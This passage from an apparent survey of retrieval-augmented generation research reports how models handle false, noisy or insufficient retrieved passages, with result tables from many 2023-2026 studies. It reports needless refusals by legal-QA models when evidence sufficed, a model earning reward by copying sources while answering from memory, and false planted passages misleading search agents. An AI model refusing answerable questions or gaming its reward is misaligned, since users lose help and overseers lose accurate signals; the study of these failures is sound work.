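If the retriever returns both of these passages, which differ only in a name, a reader has to look for other signals. A third passage that names Calrissian would help only if its author did not copy the first. The film studio's own encyclopaedia is more trustworthy than an anonymous forum comment. A passage's date can settle many questions about facts that change, such as where someone lives now, but it matters less for a card game whose outcome is fixed. A model may also have learned the answer in training, which helps unless what it learned is wrong or out of date.

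A simple calculation can combine these signals. Assume that only the two answers are possible and that sources make mistakes independently. A source that is right with probability *r* multiplies the odds of its answer by *r* / (1 − *r*). If the encyclopaedia is right 90% of the time and the forum 60%, the odds of Calrissian against Jabba are

(0.9 / 0.1) ÷ (0.6 / 0.4) = 6,

which is a probability of 86%. If two more forum comments independently name Jabba, the odds fall to about 2.7, or 73%. If they only repeat the first comment, the odds stay at 6. A model whose memory favoured Calrissian by three to one would triple the odds in each case.

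Prompts seldom include information about how reliable a source is or whether one source copied another. Even when they do, models may ignore it, as they ignored the scientific references in Wan and colleagues' test.

Two passages can also give different answers when both are true. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, use the example of Michael Jordan's year of birth. One passage gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third falsely gives 1998. A good reply would include 1963 and 1956, explain which person each year belongs to, and leave out 1998.

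### How often a false passage replaces a right answer

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured how often a single false statement makes a system switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. They first asked 15 systems each question without passages and recorded which questions each system answered correctly. They then supplied a passage in which they had changed one assertion to support a particular wrong answer. The "misleading rate" is the share of a system's initially correct answers that changed to that wrong answer.

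One version of the instructions told the system to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The other let the system override the documents with its own knowledge. In one example, a system that had correctly answered "Tomb Raider" switched to "Uncharted" under the first version but not under the second. The table shows misleading rates on TriviaQA as percentages, averaged over three positions of the answer within the passage.

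| System | Documents first | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3 | 8.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 22.3 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 10.4 |
| Average of seven systems used through an API | 21.9 | 9.8 |
| Average of four open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) | 37.0 | 24.5 |
| Average of four search agents | 48.0 | 37.6 |

The "documents first" column partly measures instruction-following, because a system that repeats a false document is doing what it was told. The other column is better evidence of poor judgement. In that column, even Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant of the 15, gave the planted answer to about one in 17 of the questions it had answered correctly on its own.

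Allowing the seven API systems to use their own knowledge more than halved the misleading rate. When the passages were correct, their average accuracy was about 90% under both instructions. Allowing models to use their own knowledge should lower accuracy on questions where the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right. Zhou and colleagues tested this separately on 500 questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. The "documents first" instruction raised the misleading rate by 14.0 and 9.7 points, but did not clearly help the models correct their own mistakes.

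These rates cover only questions that a system can answer from memory. On other questions, it has no answer of its own to weigh against the false passage, so it would probably adopt the false answer more often.

### Why a right answer is weak evidence of discernment

A model can resist a false passage without weighing the evidence. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage that repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that answers "no" may have noticed the conflict, or it may have ignored the passage or recalled the answer.

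Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on 2,250 questions with altered passages. One prompt told the model to use the passages but override them if they conflicted with established facts. Another set out five steps: state the answer the passages imply, state its own answer, compare the two, find the claim that causes any conflict and check it against established knowledge, and then decide. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of the four kinds of alteration and the average for all four.

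| Prompt | Names swapped | Dates shifted | Average of four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 43.7 | 50.0 | 44.7 |
| Ordinary prompt | 58.4 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
| Told to override false claims | 79.3 | 70.0 | 73.5 |
| Five steps | 88.0 | 71.3 | 78.1 |

The simple instruction provided about 70% of the total gain. Neither prompt clearly helped with shifted dates, perhaps because a model is less likely to remember an exact date than a name.

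The 88.0% for swapped names is hard to interpret because it is twice what the model scored without passages. Either the altered passages still contained clues to the right answer, or the test without passages understated what the model knew. Gemini also wrote the alterations itself. In a harsher test, which inserted common misconceptions into the context, accuracy with the ordinary prompt was only 15.0%.

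Three Claude models scored 76.0% to 79.4% on the altered passages with the ordinary prompt, and using the five steps raised their scores by 2.2 to 4.6 points. To test whether the answers depended on the written steps, Chen and colleagues inserted mistakes into the steps or cut them short. Only Gemini's answers were highly sensitive to these changes, so the Claude models' written explanations of how they resolved a conflict may have had little influence on their answers.

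### Several answers and several false passages

Wang and colleagues built a dataset, RAMDocs, in which ambiguity, false passages and irrelevant passages occur together. It has 500 questions with an average of 5.5 passages each, of which 3.8 support a correct answer. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and no false one.

With all the passages in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6, GPT-4o-mini 25.0 and Qwen 2.5 72B 20.6. These scores are low partly because a reply that gives only one of two correct answers gets no credit.

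Another method tested was a debate between copies of the same model. Each copy read one passage and answered from it alone. Another copy summarised the answers, and the others could then revise theirs, for up to three rounds. This raised the scores on RAMDocs to 34.4, 28.0 and 26.4, a small improvement for a method that uses up to about 20 model calls per question. Debate helped much more on FaithEval, where the passages conflict but only one answer is correct, raising Llama's score from 27.3 to 43.1 and Qwen's from 38.5 to 57.7.

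Two further tests of Llama show the limits of treating agreement between passages as a sign that an answer is correct. In the first, every passage was true, but one correct answer had a single supporting passage and the other had up to three. As the imbalance grew, performance with the single prompt fell by up to 8%, which the researchers attribute to the model favouring the better-supported answer. In the second, two correct answers had one supporting passage each, and performance fell by 46% when the researchers added up to three passages supporting the same false answer. A careful person who knew nothing about the subject might have failed this test too, because the false answer had the most support.

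### Training a model to detect altered passages

In *Why So Gullible?* (2023), Hong, Kim and colleagues trained FiD to label each passage as original or altered while it learned to answer questions. They altered passages by replacing the correct answer with a random name of the same type, such as "Kobe Bryant" for "Michael Jordan". They also tested GPT-3.5 without training it, either telling it to find the altered passages or giving it FiD's labels. The table shows EM on Natural Questions with five passages per question.

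| Method | None altered | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 63.3 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| FiD trained to detect alterations | 63.2 | 51.8 | 45.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5 told to find them | 54.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| GPT-3.5 with FiD's labels | 56.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 |

Detecting the altered passages helps, but most of the drop in score remains. GPT-3.5 scored 36.8 without any passages, which is higher than its score when 35% of the passages were altered, whether or not it was given FiD's labels.

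When a quarter of the passages were altered, FiD flagged 65% of the altered ones, and about 96% of the passages it flagged had been altered. It may have detected signs of editing. In over a quarter of the altered passages that the researchers checked, the new name clashed with the surrounding text. For example, one passage credited "Patrick Denham" with founding Victoria's Secret but still called his wife "Gaye Raymond". FiD is unlikely to have recognised so many falsehoods from memory, since it could answer only 14.7% of the questions without passages. It also could not compare passages, because it labelled each one separately.

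Hong and colleagues argue that the detector did not rely on shortcuts, since it also helped on TriviaQA, which it had not seen in training. This is weak evidence because they altered the TriviaQA passages too, which could have left the same traces.

To reduce such traces, GPT-3.5 rewrote passages for training and GPT-4 rewrote them for testing. FiD still labelled passages accurately, but its EM on Natural Questions rose by only 1.2 to 2.3 points when passages were altered, so recognising a false passage evidently did not guarantee that FiD would ignore it. When GPT-3.5 tried to find the rewritten passages itself, it did little better than flipping a coin for each passage. It found about half of them, and the share of its flags that were correct was only slightly above the share of passages that were altered.

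### When the passages do not settle the question

*Sufficient Context* counts passages as sufficient if they support a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. By this definition, the Jabba passage is sufficient on its own. Adding the gold passage makes the set insufficient, because the two contradict each other. Checking for sufficiency can therefore detect an unresolved conflict, but it cannot replace checking for truth.

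The researchers found that retrieved passages make models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without passages but on only 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this fall is desirable, because many of the passages contained the answer. But all the models gave many wrong answers when the passages lacked enough information to answer the question, and 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions had such passages.

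Abstaining whenever the evidence is insufficient would be too cautious, because the stronger models still answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly. Most of these correct answers probably came from stored knowledge. In other cases, the passages supplied missing information or the model guessed right on a yes/no question.

Whether a model should answer depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering is better than refusing when

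*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer is nine times as harmful, the threshold rises to 90%.

*Sufficient Context* describes a method that lets developers choose such a threshold. It predicts errors from the model's stated confidence and a second model's judgement of whether the passages are sufficient. On HotpotQA, the answers given were more accurate with this method than with confidence alone, and the gain for Gemma 27B reached over 10 points. On MuSiQue, the sufficiency label did not help Gemma. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral on examples with the target "I don't know", but the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

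In *Magic Mushroom*, Zhang and colleagues supplied ten passages that were all noise, including false ones. Qwen 2.5 7B also declined fewer questions in this test, 45.2% with the noise compared with 65.6% without passages. The 72B version declined more often with the noise, rising from 34.7% to 45.3%, but its correctness score still fell from 41.2 to 14.2, so it often relied on the noise or refused questions it could have answered. Passages that nearly copied the gold passage but stated false facts did the most harm, and irrelevant passages did the least.

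### Unsupported answers and needless refusals

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake. They tested four open models, with 14 to 744 billion parameters, on 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The models had to answer using only the supplied passages.

In one set of tests, the researchers removed the gold passage and others on its topic, then supplied ten passages that were either random or chosen by a retriever. The correct response was to refuse. In another set, they gave the models the gold passage, either alone or with nine others, and counted a reply as ideal if it was correct, complete and fully supported by the passages. The table shows percentages of replies.

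| Other passages | Refused when evidence was missing | Tried to answer with gold | Ideal answer with gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.2 | 67.2 |
| Random | 95.0 | 78.5 | 64.0 |
| BM25 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 61.8 |
| Contriever | 76.8 | 72.8 | 57.5 |
| Nomic | 73.8 | 75.0 | 57.5 |

The models almost always refused to answer when given random passages. They refused only about 74% to 77% of the time when the three retrievers supplied passages that were on topic but lacked the evidence.

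They also refused when they should have answered. Even when given only the gold passage, they did not attempt an answer in almost 19% of cases. One question asked whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. According to the passage, the court "may" excuse a juror who cannot be impartial, which is enough to answer that the judge does not have to. One reply gave this answer, but another stated that the evidence was insufficient.

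In Franzone and colleagues' results, added passages seem to do most of their harm by causing more refusals, although they attribute most of it to worse answers. Adding Contriever passages to the gold passage lowered the rate of ideal answers by 9.7 points and the rate of attempts by 8.4. Among the replies that attempted an answer, the ideal share fell only from 83% to 79%.

The balance between the two mistakes depends on how often the retriever finds the gold passage. Suppose a system behaves as these models did with Contriever, and the retriever finds the gold passage for 80 questions out of 100. The system would needlessly refuse about 22 questions and give an unsupported answer to about 5. If the retriever found the passage for only 50, there would be about 14 needless refusals and 12 unsupported answers. These figures are rough, because other models judged the replies and a single gold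 passage may not always contain everything a full legal answer needs.

Training a model on examples of good and bad refusals can teach it to judge replies by their length. Franzone and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Ministral to pick the better of two replies. In the dataset they used, refusals averaged about 11 tokens and the answers they were compared with about 100. Training on the original legal examples raised the model's accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. After they rewrote refusals and other bad replies to match the length of good answers, training raised it to 81.8%. Some of the larger gain may come from familiarity with the rewritten style, which the test examples shared.

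### A different response for each case

In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) train a generator to choose between answering and abstaining. They first sort questions by whether the model can already answer them without passages (correct in all ten attempts) and whether the passages contain the correct answer (as judged by GPT-4o). Each group then gets its own preferred and rejected responses.

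| Model knows it | Passages hold it | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | Wrong answers taken from the passages, "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | Wrong answers, "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers, and the correct answer |

In the last group, the method rejects even "Lando Calrissian", because a model with no basis for that answer could only have guessed it. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected ones.

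ERA also gives some examples more weight. Two small added components read the model's internal activations, one with the passages in the input and one without. Each divides a total of 1 between "supported" (S), "unsupported" (U) and uncertainty. The conflict between them is

κ = m₁(S) × m₂(U) + m₁(U) × m₂(S),

where m₁ comes from the input without passages and m₂ from the input with them. If the first component gives 0.7 to "supported" and 0.1 to "unsupported", and the second gives 0.1 and 0.8, then κ = 0.57. The weight on the example is 1 + κ × (1 − the second component's uncertainty), or about 1.51.

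κ measures how much the two components disagree about whether the passages hold the answer. This is narrower than Shin and colleagues' description of it as the conflict between the model's knowledge and the passages. "Supported" covers both groups in which the passages hold the answer, whether or not the model knows it, so the component that sees only the question has to predict whether the search succeeded. κ can therefore be high without the model's remembered answer differing from the one in the passages.

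The next table compares ERA with Divide-Then-Align (DTA), an earlier method that uses the same four groups. The figures are percentages for questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions.

| Model and method | Answerable questions answered correctly | Given answers that were correct | Unanswerable questions refused | Refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, DTA | 49.0 | 54.4 | 59.6 | 48.1 |
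| Llama 3.1 8B, ERA | 53.7 | 68.0 | 75.9 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, DTA | 43.6 | 41.0 | 47.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, ERA | 62.2 | 53.2 | 40.8 | 71.5 |

ERA has the better overall balance for both models, though it shifts them in different directions. With ERA, Llama refuses about three quarters of the questions it should, but half of its refusals are needless. Qwen makes fewer needless refusals but answers 59% of the questions it should refuse.

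Noisy passages still cause many errors after this training. On questions that the models had answered correctly in all ten attempts without passages, ERA's accuracy with noisy passages was 50.4% for Llama and 60.6% for Qwen. DTA scored 51.0% and 38.0%, so ERA improved on DTA only for Qwen.

Shin and colleagues tested the models on unfamiliar material by writing questions about events listed on Wikipedia between 2010 and 2025. Qwen trained with DTA refused too often, even when the passages contained the answer. Training it with ERA instead roughly doubled the F1 for answers and kept the F1 for refusals high, which suggests that the ERA-trained model relies less on refusal patterns memorised in training.

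False passages remain a problem for the four groups themselves. If a model has not learned who owned the Falcon, ERA's preferred response is "Lando Calrissian" when the passage names him and "I don't know" when it names Jabba the Hutt. Both passages look like good evidence, so the model can learn to treat them differently only if something besides the name indicates which one is false.

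## Reasoning models and search agents under noise

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing, so it can compare passages before it commits to an answer. A search agent chooses its own queries and reads the results, and it can search again for better passages. The models in the earlier experiments lacked these ways of dealing with bad passages. But a bad passage can also mislead the model's reasoning or cause the agent to search for the wrong thing next.

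### Reasoning models on retrieval tasks

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on NoisyBench, their collection of 11 datasets. Three of the datasets involve retrieved documents: MuSiQue, MultihopRAG (questions that combine several news articles) and SealQA (questions for which web searches return conflicting results). The others cover mathematics, science, logic, social bias, attitudes such as a wish to survive, and customer-service tasks with software tools.

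Each model answered every question under four conditions: with no distractor, with random documents, with random chats between other people and a chatbot, and with hard negatives that resemble the question. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the models.

| Model | SealQA, no distractor | SealQA, hard negatives | MultihopRAG, no distractor | MultihopRAG, hard negatives | MuSiQue, no distractor | MuSiQue, hard negatives |
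|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 | 64.0 | 84.0 | 33.0 | 87.3 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 37.6 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 85.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 54.4 | 41.5 | 65.0 | 28.0 | 75.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 31.7 | 75.8 | 29.0 | 70.0 | 16.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro loses about 50 points on MultihopRAG and MuSiQue but only 1.6 on SealQA. Of the three datasets, gpt-oss-120b loses the most points on SealQA and very few on MultihopRAG. Random documents lower Gemini's score by at most 3 points on each dataset, but they lower DeepSeek-R1's score on MultihopRAG to 41.0, far below its score with hard negatives.

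Some of these contrasts may come from how the researchers ran the models. With hard negatives on MultihopRAG, five of the seven models score between 26 and 33, while DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b score above 63. Lee and colleagues ran only those two through an outside service, Together AI. In a later table, the untrained Qwen3-30B scores 61.0 on this test instead of 28.0. Gemini's 51-point loss is therefore less certain than it appears.

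### What the hard negatives contain

For the three retrieval datasets, Lee and colleagues used the hard negatives that came with each benchmark. For the other tasks, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write hard negatives, with instructions to leave the correct answer unchanged and not to make another answer correct. Two further checks removed 2.7% of the examples. The generated texts are therefore meant to be distracting rather than false.

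Generated text can still suggest a wrong answer. One question in the social-bias test names two parents who refused to sign a permission slip and asks which of them strictly obeys their husband. The correct answer is that there is not enough information. The generated text added a story in which one parent, Noor, listened to her husband and accepted his view, and the model answered "Noor". The story arguably supplied the information that was supposed to be missing.

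The benchmarks' own hard negatives are mixed as well. One SealQA question is who has won the Grammy for Album of the Year most often. One supplied document names Taylor Swift, with four wins, but another credits the sound engineer Serban Ghenea with five. A careful reader can use the second document to correct the first. This may be why Gemini lost so little on SealQA, but it does not explain why gpt-oss-120b lost almost 23 points.

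In one printed MuSiQue example, a model fails without any false statement being involved. The model had to name the highest city in the state where Dell is the sixth-largest company by revenue. It identified the state as Texas, but then went through passages about Tennessee and the Great Lakes and wrote that it was stuck. It noted that a document gave the elevation of Fort Davis, the expected answer, but finally answered "Austin", where Dell has its headquarters.

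Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. When the retrieved text included hard negatives, the longer answers were less accurate on every dataset in this analysis. Question difficulty cannot explain this, since the comparison is between answers to the same question. But a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so cutting that reasoning short would not necessarily improve the answer.

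### How the average exaggerates the losses

The abstract reports a drop of "up to 80%" in performance. This comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest model without distractors, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which for 11 scores is

H = 11 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁).

A score close to zero has a large reciprocal, which can dominate the sum of reciprocals. On the retail customer-service task, this model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8 with hard negatives, and that one score accounts for about 72% of the sum. If it had stayed at 10.2, the harmonic mean would have been 18.6, a drop of 43%.

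The ordinary average of the model's 11 scores falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary average falls by 29%, compared with the published 38%. These losses are still large, but the 80% figure mostly reflects one task that the first model could already barely do.

### Rewarding the answer or the evidence

Lee and colleagues then tried to remove the noise sensitivity through training. Their training set, NoisyInstruct, covers mathematics, programming, science, conversation and safety. Some examples include a distractor, some include a hint (a background text that helps without giving the answer), and others include both or neither.

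In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a target answer together with the useful reference. In reinforcement learning, it made three attempts at each question, and another model judged the final answers. A third version added what the paper calls a rationale-aware reward (RARE). The model earned this reward if it copied or paraphrased the useful text in a marked part of its output and the judge found that this part matched the reference.

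The table shows results for Qwen3-4B with hard negatives. The last column is the harmonic mean over all 11 datasets.

| Training | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 29.0 | 17.5 | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.1 | 26.0 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| Reward for the answer | 31.8 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 31.5 |
| Reward for the answer and the source | 36.7 | 32.0 | 20.5 | 33.4 |

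A reward for the answer alone cannot tell why the answer was right. Suppose a model makes three attempts at the question about the Millennium Falcon. The first finds "Lando Calrissian" in the gold passage, the second ignores the passages and remembers or guesses the name, and the third says "Jabba the Hutt". If a correct answer earns 1, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The training method compares each attempt with the group's average, so before scaling the attempts get

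+0.33, +0.33 and −0.67.

When training rewards only correct answers, it encourages a correct guess as much as an answer based on evidence. Suppose citing the right source earns another point. An attempt that finds the evidence and answers correctly then scores 2, a correct guess scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. Subtracting the average gives +1, 0 and −1, so training encourages only the attempt that found the evidence. However, a model could earn the extra point by copying the right passage and still answer from memory. Awarding the point also requires someone to know in advance which text is useful.

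Qwen3-4B's gains on the retrieval tasks are modest. Its ordinary average over the three datasets rises from 26.5 to 27.4 with the answer reward and to 29.7 with both rewards, while its mathematics score rises from 14.4 to 27.2 and 25.5, respectively. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the answer reward raises MultihopRAG from 26.0 to 47.0 and MuSiQue from 8.1 to 34.3, but adding the source reward lowers them to 45.0 and 30.3. Lee and colleagues write that the combined reward consistently does better, which is true of the averages over all 11 datasets but not of DeepSeek's results on these two.

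The baseline for Qwen3-4B is also doubtful. The untrained model averages 24.6 in the training comparison but 32.7 in the benchmark's main results, and the best training method would be only 0.7 points ahead of the higher figure. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the two scores are 20.8 and 60.7. Guessing would score about 25 with one attempt per question, and about 90 under the paper's stated rule for such tests, which counts a question as solved if any of eight attempts is right. Either the model often failed to produce a usable answer, or the scoring was not as described. In the first case, some of the benefit of reinforcement learning could come from teaching the model to finish its answers.

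The average for the combined reward with random documents is wrong. The paper reports 55.5, a gain of 55% over no training, but the 11 scores in that row have a harmonic mean of 44.6, which makes the gain 25%.

### Why fine-tuning failed here and worked on Llama 2

Supervised training on a mixture of good and bad passages helped Llama 2 but lowered Qwen3-4B's average score by about a third. The training data could explain much of the difference. Yoran and colleagues and Shen and colleagues trained on questions from the same datasets they used for testing, so their models learned the task and the answer format as well as how to handle noise. Lee and colleagues trained on one broad collection and tested on 11 other datasets.

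The starting models differ too. Qwen3-4B had already been trained extensively in reasoning, and imitating ready-made answers can overwrite that skill. Lee and colleagues blame this kind of forgetting. Llama 2 had much less reasoning skill to lose. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B are more mixed. With hard negatives, fine-tuning raised its mathematics score from 26.7 to 40.0 but lowered its MultihopRAG score from 26.0 to 17.0.

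Short training examples may have contributed to the failure, because fine-tuning cut examples off at 8,192 tokens and most distractors in the tests are longer than 12,000 tokens. But reinforcement learning used shorter prompts, of at most 4,096 tokens, and did not cause the same damage. Lee and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the same examples without the distractors, so the noise may have contributed little to the failure.

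Fine-tuning can work on reasoning models from the same family. In *RAGShaper*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 30- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning models on complete search sessions recorded from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. Each example contains the stronger model's reasoning and queries as well as its answer, so the smaller models can imitate how it handles bad search results.

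### Search agents trained with distractors

Tao and colleagues generated their training sessions in several steps:

1. A program started from a Wikipedia entry, searched for related facts and wrote distracting documents about them.
2. A language model turned a chain of these facts into a question and answer.
3. The teacher model tried to answer the question by searching. Its first search always returned two of the written distractors. Later searches did so half the time, but never twice in a row.
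4. The researchers kept only sessions whose final answer had an F1 above 0.9.

The distractors were of four kinds. Some had the right topic but the wrong year or version, some stated a direct link that skipped a step in the reasoning, some contained only a fragment of the answer, and some presented a mistaken opinion. The teacher was not told that the distractors had been planted.

After this training, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged an exact-match (EM) score of 48.8 on four question-answering datasets, compared with 33.8 for a version trained without the distractors. The version without distractors scored about 20 points lower on Bamboogle and AmbigQA, and about 10 points lower on PopQA and Natural Questions.

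That 15-point difference probably overstates the value of training with noise. Removing the distractors lowered F1 by only 8.2 points, from 59.8 to 51.6, so many of the extra exact matches may reflect better-worded answers. It also changed the training questions, because the program favoured chains with the most documents, counting distractors. The questions left after the removal may have been poorer training material, since the model trained on them did worse than one trained on the same number of human-written questions, which averaged 42.3 without any planted distractors. The tests used ordinary search results with no added noise, so they measure general search ability more than resistance to distractors.

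### Search-R1 with replaced passages

Search-R1 learned to search by reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) lists it among the first open search agents trained this way. In *TRIO*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Search-R1 under noise by replacing one or three of the top five passages with passages the retriever had ranked near 1,000th.

They compared it with DRAG, in which untrained models debate what to search for, and with their own system, TRIO. TRIO trains three separate models to write queries, judge whether the evidence is sufficient and answer the question. The table shows EM in per cent.

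| System | MuSiQue, none replaced | MuSiQue, 1 of 5 | MuSiQue, 3 of 5 | Bamboogle, none replaced | Bamboogle, 1 of 5 | Bamboogle, 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 46.4 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| DRAG | 11.7 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| TRIO (8B) | 18.6 | 17.1 | 13.5 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 40.0 |

The figures support Ren and colleagues' statement that Search-R1 is unusually sensitive, but the pattern is strange. On MuSiQue, nearly all the loss comes after the third replacement, whereas on Bamboogle most comes after the first. The score of 1.4 is also far below the 5.3 that an untrained Llama 3.1 8B reached with one ordinary search. The agent may have been failing to finish or to answer in the expected form, as some models did in the replication of *The Power of Noise*.

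Replacing retrieved passages with distractors can also remove the evidence, so such a test mixes noise with missing information. *SEEDS* (2026) avoids this by keeping every available document that contains the answer and replacing only some of the unhelpful ones with distractors on the same topic. Its agent looks at short previews and decides which documents to read in full. It selected fewer than 8% of the added distractors, and its exact-match score rose from 41.6 to 42.9 when 80% of the unhelpful documents were replaced. Agents that read the top few results lost accuracy on the same material. Screening out distractors before they enter the prompt may therefore be easier than ignoring them afterwards.

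Adding noise to reinforcement learning did not reliably make agents more robust. In *SOAR* (2026), Search-R1 and a similar agent, IKEA, scored an average of 0.038 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 when the training searches contained deliberate noise. Search-R1's fabrication rate rose from 16.1% to 18.2%. *SOAR* attributes these results to the agents learning to distrust their search results and rely more on faulty memory. Rewarding only the answer does nothing to prevent this. With the paper's own method, which takes the source of the information into account, scores fell by 0.019 and the fabrication rate rose by 0.3 percentage points.

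### How one bad passage can affect later searches

An agent writes each new query after reading everything it has found so far. Suppose its first search on the Falcon question returns the false passage about Jabba the Hutt. It might next search for "Jabba the Hutt Falcon card game", which would bring up more pages about Jabba and fewer about Calrissian. The new pages could seem to confirm the false passage, even if none of them contains the claim that Jabba ever owned the ship.

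A longer search also has more chances to go wrong. If each of five steps has a 10% chance of error and the agent never recovers, it succeeds 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, it succeeds 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. An agent's ability to recover can therefore matter as much as its accuracy at any one step.

Lee and colleagues compared the same reasoning models with and without tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The tools improved performance when there were no distractors but reduced it under all three kinds of noise. The researchers suggest that the agents relied too heavily on tool results, carried mistaken guesses into later steps and kept searching based on bad material. The researchers did not measure these causes separately.

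In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) created four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that search agents could not answer from memory. In half of the tests, Shah and Ozgur changed only the first search, placing one false but plausible article at the top of its results. With this article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could make up to 100 rounds of searches and page visits and the true articles were still available. Usually no other article supported the false claim, while several independent articles supported the truth. The agents rarely searched further to resolve the conflict and remained confident in their wrong answers.

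Noise in the last round of searching cannot affect later searches. *HyperEyes* (2026), a study of agents that search with images and text, took search sessions that had led to correct answers and added misleading snippets to the last round only. With ten of these snippets for every genuine piece of evidence, the main model still answered 90.6% correctly. This loss is much smaller than GPT-5's, but the snippets were not written to assert a particular falsehood, and the models and questions were different. No test has compared the effect of the same bad passage in an early search and in a late one.

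Agents often search narrowly. *Harness-Search* (2026) compares the wording of later queries with that of the first and finds that several existing agents drift back to their original terms. Its system has a component that can reject an agent's decision to stop and send it back to search. In 1,667 cases where this happened, documents supporting the answer were still missing, and further searching found at least one of them in only 347, about a fifth. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that two other agents, AutoRefine and ReSeek, issued fewer distinct queries as their reinforcement learning went on. Training can therefore make it harder for an agent to recover from a bad start.

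The most recent test, from November 2026, gives less support to the idea that a mistaken belief steers the search. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, had each model answer difficult questions without documents, then put one of its wrong answers into the conversation as an earlier guess. They used open models with 30 to 120 billion parameters, which were well behind the strongest commercial models at the time. Two of these models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano, completed the main search experiment.

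The wrong guess raised the share of answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. But it did not measurably change which pages the agents retrieved. The pages retrieved in runs with and without the guess differed about as much as those from two runs without it. The experiment planted only a hedged guess. A false passage might influence later queries more because it supplies names and details to search for.

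The agents also failed in ways that better retrieval would not fix. When Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, both agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Giving them the decisive passage directly, instead of a neutral one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. In 19 of 51 runs, however, Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer.

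Some models can repeat a mistake even when the evidence is already in the prompt and they no longer need to search. In a separate test of this condition, Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2% when the conversation included its own wrong answer, stated confidently. The other three models' accuracy changed by no more than two points. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, more often because it declined to answer than because it agreed with the user.

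## Whether the model's activations distinguish good evidence from bad

When a model repeats a wrong answer from a bad passage, it may have computed no signal that the passage is bad, or it may have computed one and repeated the answer anyway. The answer alone does not show which happened, so researchers try to tell the two apart by examining activations, the numbers a model computes between reading its input and writing its answer.

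### Linear probes

A language model processes its input in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Researchers usually examine the hidden state of the prompt's last token, because it can include information from the whole prompt and the model uses it to compute the start of its answer.

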